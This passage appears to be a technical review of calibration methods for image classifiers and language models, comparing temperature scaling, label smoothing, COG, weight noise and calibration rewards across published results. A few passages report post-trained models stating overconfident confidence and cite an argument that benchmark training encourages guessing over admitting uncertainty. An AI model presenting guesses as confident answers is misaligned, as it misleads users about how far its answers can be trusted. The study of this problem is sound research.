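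Temperature scaling can't recover a distinction that the logits no longer contain. Suppose that in a two-class problem, half the images are clear and half are so ambiguous that each class is equally likely. A network that has memorised its training labels may have the same large margin on both kinds. If so, the best temperature gives every image a confidence of 0.75, because the network is right on 75% of new images. ECE is then zero, even though the correct confidence is 1 for clear images and 0.5 for ambiguous ones. Test cross-entropy is 0.56, while a network that could tell the two kinds apart would reach 0.35. Training on blends could help by discouraging certainty in the region between the classes.

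The two results on mixup are compatible. The 2023 experiments test mixup as people normally use it, on benchmarks where most images have a clear class, while the theorem covers a modified version on data with substantial overlap between classes. Both results depend on how much of the difference between clear and doubtful inputs the logits preserve.

Some methods related to noise keep an advantage after correction, including SAM in the transformer that Tan and colleagues trained on ImageNet, and NeSCal in most of its tests. But SAM doesn't perturb the weights at random and NeSCal adds no noise, so neither result is direct evidence about random noise.

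A loss aimed at calibration can help too. Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (2021), added a penalty based on ECE to the training loss. Ordinary ECE can't serve as a loss because a small change in confidence usually leaves a prediction in the same bin. They let each prediction belong partly to several bins, so that the error changes smoothly with the weights. On CIFAR-100, the penalty cut ECE by 82% compared with plain cross-entropy, and by 70% compared with cross-entropy followed by temperature scaling. Accuracy fell by 0.7% in relative terms. Training can therefore lower ECE further than temperature scaling does, but this penalty, unlike training noise, is based on a measure of calibration error.

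### Refine first, then calibrate

Berta and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that training should focus on refinement and leave calibration until the end. Calibration error and refinement error usually reach their lowest points at different epochs, so the usual practice of keeping the epoch with the lowest validation loss is a compromise between the two. This needlessly sacrifices some refinement, because temperature scaling can remove most of the calibration error later.

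They instead fit a temperature after every epoch and keep the epoch with the lowest validation loss after scaling. This loss estimates the refinement error. The chosen epoch is often a later one, when the unscaled network is more overconfident but separates the classes better.

They tested the procedure with an 18-layer ResNet and a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They trained each network ten times with crops, flips and cutout, which hides a square of the image. Temperature scaling lowered test cross-entropy, and choosing the epoch by the loss after scaling lowered it further. Choosing the epoch by accuracy worked less consistently. On tabular data, choosing by the scaled loss helped on most datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but results on smaller datasets were noisy.

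The same rule is a sensible way to choose the strength of training noise. If noise only lowers confidence, the scaled validation loss will hardly change, and the noise isn't needed. But if the scaled loss falls, the noise has improved what the network learned. By this standard, crops and flips are better justified than label smoothing, since they greatly improve accuracy as well. There are far fewer direct comparisons after scaling for dropout, weight noise and gradient noise.

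### Calibration during training

By contrast, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) argue in *Calibration in One Go* that a single training run should address both accuracy and calibration. They object that fitting a correction afterwards treats the trained network as fixed. Many sets of weights fit the training data about equally well, and the one that training reaches may not be the easiest to calibrate.

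Their method, COG, trains the correction alongside the rest of the network, on the same images and with the same loss, but at a lower learning rate. In the simplest version, the existing last layer acts as the correction, with a learning rate between a twentieth and a hundredth of the rate for the other layers. The method adds no parameters and needs no separate held-out set to fit the correction, but choosing the learning rates still requires validation data.

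The table gives their results for a 101-layer ResNet, with ECE computed from ten bins.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 cross-entropy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 cross-entropy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.5% | 0.64 | 65.0% | 2.98 | 0.266 |
| Temperature scaling | 90.5% | 0.38 | 65.0% | 1.78 | 0.189 |
| Label smoothing | 90.1% | 0.43 | 65.8% | 1.58 | 0.041 |
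| COG, last layer | 89.9% | 0.38 | 70.5% | 1.08 | 0.080 |

On CIFAR-10, COG only matched temperature scaling, and matrix scaling beat both, with a cross-entropy of 0.28. COG's large advantage on CIFAR-100 is doubtful for two reasons.

First, the temperature was probably a poor fit. An ECE of 0.189 after scaling is implausibly high for a network that is simply overconfident. Wang and colleagues started from a similar ECE on CIFAR-100 and reduced it to 0.014. Kalampalikis and colleagues used the original 2017 code to find the temperature, and Berta and colleagues had found that the step sizes in existing code sometimes gave suboptimal results. Berta and colleagues instead repeatedly halve the interval that contains the best 1/T, which is safe because the loss is convex in 1/T.

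Second, the training schedules differed. COG's learning rates fell tenfold every ten epochs, so the network had almost stopped changing after about 50 of its 300 epochs. The ordinary networks used one fixed starting rate of 0.0001, apparently without those cuts. Since overconfidence tends to grow late in training, the schedule could explain much of COG's lower ECE, and perhaps its higher accuracy.

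In the experiments, adding label smoothing to a network that was already well calibrated made its calibration worse. On SVHN, it raised COG's accuracy from 95.8% to 96.3%, but also raised ECE from 0.011 to 0.074. The new ECE is about twice the error rate, so the network had become underconfident. On CIFAR-100, smoothing raised COG's accuracy by two percentage points but also raised cross-entropy from 1.08 to 1.31.

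COG is most clearly convenient for networks with many outputs. Kalampalikis and colleagues trained one network to recognise 40 facial attributes, for which temperature scaling would ordinarily require 40 temperatures. COG needed no separate corrections, and its average Brier score was 0.14, compared with 0.15 for temperature scaling.

### Held-out data and distribution shift

Temperature scaling needs labelled data that the network hasn't trained on. This is rarely a serious problem, because fitting a single parameter takes few examples. Wang and colleagues got low ECEs with validation sets of about 1,000 images, and ordinary training gave lower ECEs than the regularised methods at every size they tried.

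A bigger weakness is that the temperature is only right for data like the held-out set. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested several methods on increasingly corrupted images and other shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test data and under slight shift, but fell behind as the shift grew. Ensembles of separately trained networks did best overall, and dropout at test time also tended to beat temperature scaling under strong shift. Both methods average multiple predictions, so their advantage isn't evidence that training noise improves a single network.

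*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a model to stay calibrated when the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels does not. Among all the inputs that receive a given set of predicted probabilities, the average true probability of each class must be the same in the old and new data.

For example, suppose a network gives confidence 0.8 to both sharp and blurred images, but is right on 90% of the sharp ones and 70% of the blurred ones. If the two kinds are equally common, it is right 80% of the time overall, so it is calibrated. If nine in ten new images are blurred, it is right only 72% of the time, and the temperature fitted on the equal mixture is now wrong. A network that gave sharp images confidence 0.9 and blurred ones 0.7 would stay calibrated whatever the mixture.

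Label smoothing often does well under shift, even though we might expect it to do badly because it makes easy and hard images look more alike. For example, these results from Kalampalikis and colleagues show test cross-entropy on rotated SVHN digits and corrupted CIFAR images.

| Method | SVHN, rotated | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.29 | 2.03 | 5.70 |
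| Temperature scaling | 3.05 | 1.19 | 3.32 |
| Label smoothing | 2.19 | 1.03 | 2.54 |
| COG, last layer | 2.43 | 1.57 | 2.88 |

Label smoothing beat temperature scaling on all three datasets, with similar accuracy, probably because its lower starting confidence offsets some of the overconfidence that distribution shift causes. On the rotated digits, a uniform guess, which gives every class a probability of 0.1, would have a log loss of 2.30. The smoothed network did only slightly better than this, and the temperature-scaled network did worse.

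The comparison probably makes label smoothing look better than it should, because the temperatures were poorly fitted, at least on CIFAR-100. Kalampalikis and colleagues fitted matrix scaling on familiar data, using different code. Under shift, it had a lower cross-entropy than label smoothing on both rotated SVHN (2.14) and corrupted CIFAR-10 (0.84). On CIFAR-100, it failed to converge.

Label smoothing also made it harder to recognise images from outside the known classes on SVHN and CIFAR-10. It lowered the AUC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images by confidence from 0.948 to 0.806 on SVHN and from 0.840 to 0.722 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, smoothing helped slightly. Temperature scaling improved the AUC by about 0.01 on all three datasets.

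Practitioners can also adapt the correction to shift. Karandikar and colleagues chose the temperature by minimising their smooth version of ECE instead of cross-entropy, which reduced ECE more than standard temperature scaling did, particularly on corrupted images. Roschewitz and colleagues found that corrections were most robust when the data used to fit them included a small number of images unrelated to the task. Dong and colleagues used unlabelled images from the new setting. They added a training penalty that compared groups of old and new images with the same confidence, and used a second classifier to estimate the true class probabilities in each group. Their method can only work as well as those estimates, which may become less accurate on unfamiliar images.

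## Evidence from language models

A language model is also a classifier. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Unlike an image network, it has tens or hundreds of thousands of classes, and it usually makes several predictions to produce one answer. "Confidence" can therefore mean different things, and a result for one kind may not hold for another.

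### Three meanings of confidence

The simplest measure of a language model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the next token. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability of that letter is its confidence, and researchers can compute ECE much as they do for image classifiers.

For longer answers, multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of one exact wording, but the same answer can be worded in several ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore sample 50 answers, group them by meaning, and use the share of the largest group as the confidence. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.99 and 0.99, the wording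 has a probability of 0.59 but the geometric mean is 0.84, so a model can look overconfident by this measure even if every token probability is correct.

A model can also state its confidence in words, such as "my confidence is 0.75". It generates this number as text, so the number may not match the probabilities the model assigns. The data company Scale asked models to state their confidence in their answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, answered 8% of the questions correctly, with an average stated confidence of 93%. The later o3 answered 20% correctly, with an average stated confidence of 55%.

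Evidence conflicts on whether a model's stated confidence is more reliable than its token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that stated confidence is better calibrated in instruction-tuned models. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, cite other work in which stated confidence is less reliable than probabilities and agreement between samples.

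### Calibration before and after post-training

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Post-training turns this base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (instruction tuning) on example answers and continues with methods that reward preferred or correct answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is an early reference for worse calibration after post-training. The base model and the version trained on human feedback did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report as evidence that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves.

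Later results are mostly similar. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and maths questions, using models with 0.5 to about 70 billion weights. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whatever their size, while post-trained models were often overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step about maths were underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 samples. For multiple-choice questions, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports worse calibration after instruction tuning in every language tested.

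Huang, Li and colleagues compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. After post-training, errors with a confidence of at least 0.95 were 10 to 35 times as common. That ratio overstates the change in calibration, because confident right answers became more common too. The table shows how often the confident answers were right.

| Model | Confident answers, base | Share right | Confident answers, post-trained | Share right | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
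|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,475 | 96% | 5,499 | 75% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,935 | 97% | 6,908 | 74% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,831 | 96% | 8,788 | 77% | 0.066 | 0.371 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1,444 | 97% | 5,592 | 89% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,746 | 97% | 5,326 | 89% | 0.017 | 0.264 |

The exact figures are uncertain. The main results give the Mistral-7B base model an accuracy of 52.3%, but the breakdown gives 28.5% on one question set and 45.1% on the other, which are both too low to average 52.3%. Confident errors rise sharply in both the main results and the breakdown.

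The prompt format also affects how many confident errors a model makes. When Huang, Li and colleagues removed the chat formatting, LLaMA-3-8B's confident errors fell from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for the base model. This removed most of the increase over the base model for LLaMA-3-8B, about two-thirds of it for Qwen3-8B and about half for Mistral-7B. Changes in the weights therefore explain most of the increase only for Mistral-7B, and by a small margin, although the researchers attribute most of the increase to them.

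They also followed one LLaMA-3.1-8B model through post-training. Of the answers it gave with at least 0.95 confidence, 96% were correct for the base model and 92% after supervised fine-tuning. The share fell to 88% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and to 87% after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

The DPO loss is

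−ln σ(β × gap),

where the gap measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, and β is a constant. Like cross-entropy, this loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Ten epochs of DPO on Mistral-7B raised ECE from 0.282 after the first epoch to 0.410, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. When Huang, Li and colleagues stopped rewarding gaps above a limit, accuracy stayed at 47.6% and ECE rose only to 0.363. If both models were overconfident in every bin, their final average confidence was the same, 83.9%. The limit therefore improved ECE by preserving accuracy, although it also reduced the number of errors made with near-certainty.

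Studies disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it left Mistral-7B much better calibrated than DPO did, which they expected because fine-tuning still uses a proper loss. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that it clearly harmed calibration on multiple-choice questions. Both results are possible, since a proper loss favours calibration only on data like the training examples. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) reports that fine-tuning improved calibration more often than it harmed it in models that answer questions about images.

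Random sampling at test time does little to correct a post-trained model's overconfidence. Huang, Li and colleagues measured how well disagreement between sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.78 for base models but 0.51 after post-training, which is barely better than chance. Averaging over samples can't lower confidence if every sample contains the same mistake.

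### Why pretraining leaves less to memorise

The image networks in the experiments on overconfidence typically trained on each image 200 or 300 times, while a language model usually trains on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times. On the first pass, it predicts each passage before learning from it, so it can't lower its training loss by memorising the passage, and the loss also measures how well it predicts new text. Carrell and colleagues found the same benefit in image networks trained on new images in every epoch.

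Nakkiran and colleagues argue more specifically that pretraining corrects miscalibration when doing so is an easy way to lower the loss. For example, if a model has a confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence to 0.6 would reduce the cross-entropy for "right or wrong" from 0.696 to 0.673. They expect pretraining to find such improvements if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They assume that pretraining gets close to this state, and support the assumption with weaker proofs and their experiments. None of these language-model experiments varied the number of passes over the pretraining text, so the role of repetition remains an inference.

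Fine-tuning on small datasets makes memorisation easy again. In *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 on six sets of multiple-choice or true/false questions. After training with AdamW on the small version of one set, WinoGrande, the model was 66.5% accurate. Its ECE was 0.328, or 98% of its error rate, because it was almost certain of every answer. With the medium version, accuracy rose to 73.5% and ECE fell to 0.253, still 95% of the error rate, so more data reduced the errors without making the model much less certain.

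### Weight noise in fine-tuning

Cong and colleagues then replaced AdamW with IVON, the optimiser that trains with weight noise. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The table gives averages over the six datasets, with three runs on each.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 76.1% | 0.218 | 2.24 |
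| Dropout at test time, 10 samples | 76.3% | 0.202 | 2.01 |
| Stochastic weight averaging | 77.2% | 0.131 | 0.73 |
| IVON, mean weights | 78.9% | 0.172 | 1.60 |
| IVON, 10 samples | 77.8% | 0.106 | 1.11 |
| Laplace approximation | 75.7% | 0.073 | 0.65 |

IVON's mean weights had a lower ECE than AdamW on all six datasets, a more consistent result than in the image experiments. Their average ECE was 17.2%, 4.6 percentage points below AdamW's. If the models were overconfident in every bin, 2.8 of those points came from higher accuracy and 1.8 from lower confidence. Averaging predictions over ten samples of the weights lowered ECE further, to 10.6%, but also lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

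Two methods without training noise did better on calibration. Stochastic weight averaging averages the weights from several points in training. Like IVON's mean weights, the result is a single network, but it had lower ECE and cross-entropy. The Laplace approximation fits a distribution around the weights of an ordinary trained model and averages predictions over it. It had the lowest ECE and nearly the lowest cross-entropy of all the methods Cong and colleagues tested. So noisy training improved accuracy most, but it wasn't needed for the largest improvement in calibration. The comparison didn't include temperature scaling.

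### Label smoothing in instruction tuning

Huang, Lu and Zeng fine-tuned three models on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing of 0.1, and tested them on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The results below are for MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

| Instruction data | Model | Accuracy, no smoothing | Accuracy, smoothing | ECE, no smoothing | ECE, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
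| Alpaca | Mistral-7B | 57.9% | 59.0% | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| Alpaca | LLaMA3-8B | 63.8% | 63.6% | 0.113 | 0.073 |
| Alpaca | Gemma2-2B | 52.8% | 53.2% | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| Tulu3 | Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Tulu3 | LLaMA3-8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Tulu3 | Gemma2-2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.341 | 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral-7B | 60.2% | 60.2% | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| OpenHermes | LLaMA3-8B | 65.4% | 64.6% | 0.038 | 0.016 |
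| OpenHermes | Gemma2-2B | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.353 | 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered ECE in all 27 comparisons, and accuracy never changed by more than 1.1 points. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from changes in confidence. (One comparison may be a copying error, since the Mistral and Gemma results on the HellaSwag benchmark after Alpaca tuning are identical.)

It isn't obvious why smoothing works so well here, but it probably discourages large logits in general. It can't work simply by moving probability to the other three choices. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so smoothing of 0.1 gives each wrong token a target probability of only 0.0000004. A model that matched its targets exactly would still make the right letter about two million times as probable as any other letter.

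Smoothing helped much less in the versions of LLaMA 3 with 1 billion and 3 billion weights. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to vocabulary size. If all other tokens have equal logits, the top logit must lead by 13.3 to reach a probability of 0.95 with 32,000 tokens, and by 15.4 with 256,000. They prove that when the weights and activations are bounded, the width of the last hidden layer limits the size of the logits. A small model with a large vocabulary may therefore be unable to become overconfident, so smoothing would have no overconfidence to correct.

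Gemma2-2B is an exception, because it is small, has the largest vocabulary, and was the most overconfident model on MMLU. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute its overconfidence to a function that squeezes its logits into a fixed range. This explanation is unconvincing because squeezing logits normally lowers confidence.

Their main comparison also leaves out temperature scaling. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that temperature scaling reduces overconfidence in post-trained models, and proposes using the base model's confidence on unlabelled questions in place of labelled data.

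### Noise on confidence targets

Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to state better confidences, and tested on GPT-4.1-mini whether noise in the targets helped. They constructed the targets as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to each training question and find the share that agree with the most common one.
2. Replace this share with the accuracy observed at that level of agreement. If unanimous answers are right 80% of the time, for example, the target is 0.80.
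3. Add a small random amount to the target.
4. Fine-tune the model to give the most common answer and state the target confidence.

ECE was 0.05 without the noise and 0.04 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.24). The AUC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.77 without noise and 0.76 with it. Noise made the stated confidences more varied. On trivia questions, the model used 81 different values with noise and 12 without.

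The second step mattered far more. Leaving it out raised ECE by 0.27 on average, because the model's answers agreed with each other more often than they were correct. Fine-tuning with the full procedure lowered ECE on school maths problems from 0.75 to 0.04. But it raised ECE from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that was not used in training.

### Rewards for calibration

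Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model only for right answers, which gives it no reason to state its confidence accurately. A method called RLCR adds a Brier-score penalty:

reward = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². The model therefore gains both by stating the correct confidence and by finding better answers. At p = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 0.95 earns 0.24.

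Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three models gave confidences below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. This is a practical obstacle because reinforcement learning adjusts only the values a model samples. Wang, Luo and colleagues proved that if a model picks one value 99% of the time, the gradients for all the values' logits have a combined size of at most 0.02. During RLCR training, ECE fell, but confidence did not get better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

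The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, first fine-tunes the model on responses with a wide range of target confidences. Each target is the average of the model's success rate over 50 attempts at the question and the response's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts succeed, correct responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, so the average target over all 50 is 0.6, the same as the success rate. The training set contains equal numbers of responses for each target value.

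The table compares five methods that reward calibration, all rerun on Qwen3-8B. ReDoubt trains confidence after the model has learned to answer, while the other four train answering and confidence together. The models trained on maths. In the table, "other" means general reasoning and knowledge questions.

| Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUC, maths | ECE, other | ECE, other, with CalibSFT first |
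|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.255 |
| Reward for right answers only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | not given |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| ReDoubt | 65.6% | 0.169 | 0.811 | 0.240 | 0.189 |
| CoCA | 63.6% | 0.200 | 0.807 | 0.241 | 0.189 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.782 | 0.324 | 0.173 |
| C3RL | 65.6% | 0.281 | 0.684 | 0.480 | 0.174 |

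All five methods had a lower ECE than training only for correct answers, with similar accuracy. DCPO had the lowest ECE on maths but a worse AUC than RLCR. CalibSFT improved the ECE and AUC of all five, although ECE on other questions was still at least 0.17.

The noise that Steyvers and colleagues added to their targets might be useful here. It didn't directly improve calibration, but it widened the range of the model's confidence levels, and models trained with reinforcement learning lacked that range. Neither study tested target noise and reinforcement learning together.

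### Starting weights and hallucination

Cheon and Paik expect their noise warm-up to help large language models as well as image networks. If so, overconfidence left over from random starting weights might help explain hallucination, where a model presents false statements as fact. However, their preprint's experiments included no language models and did not measure hallucination.

Results on base models are evidence against random initialization as the explanation for overconfidence. Base models start from random weights, yet after pretraining they are often well calibrated and seldom make confident errors. Such errors become more common during post-training, which starts from the pretrained weights rather than random ones. Low-rank adaptation adds new matrices, but one of each pair usually starts at zero, so the model's initial outputs don't change.

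An untrained language model isn't very confident about any token, either. If its random logits have the same spread as those of a ten-class network with a confidence of about 0.3, the most probable of its 50,000 tokens has a probability of only about 0.001.

Hallucination and overconfidence are also different problems. The LLaMA-3.1-8B base model had an ECE of only 0.018 but answered 45% of the factual questions incorrectly. A calibrated model that always answers will still make false statements, but with suitably low confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites another explanation for hallucination from Kalai and colleagues (2025), who argue that training for high benchmark scores encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero score as a wrong answer, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average.

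To test the role of starting weights, researchers would have to pretrain two language models on the same text, one with a noise warm-up and one without. They would then compare the models' calibration and how often each model makes false statements, before and after both receive the same post-training.
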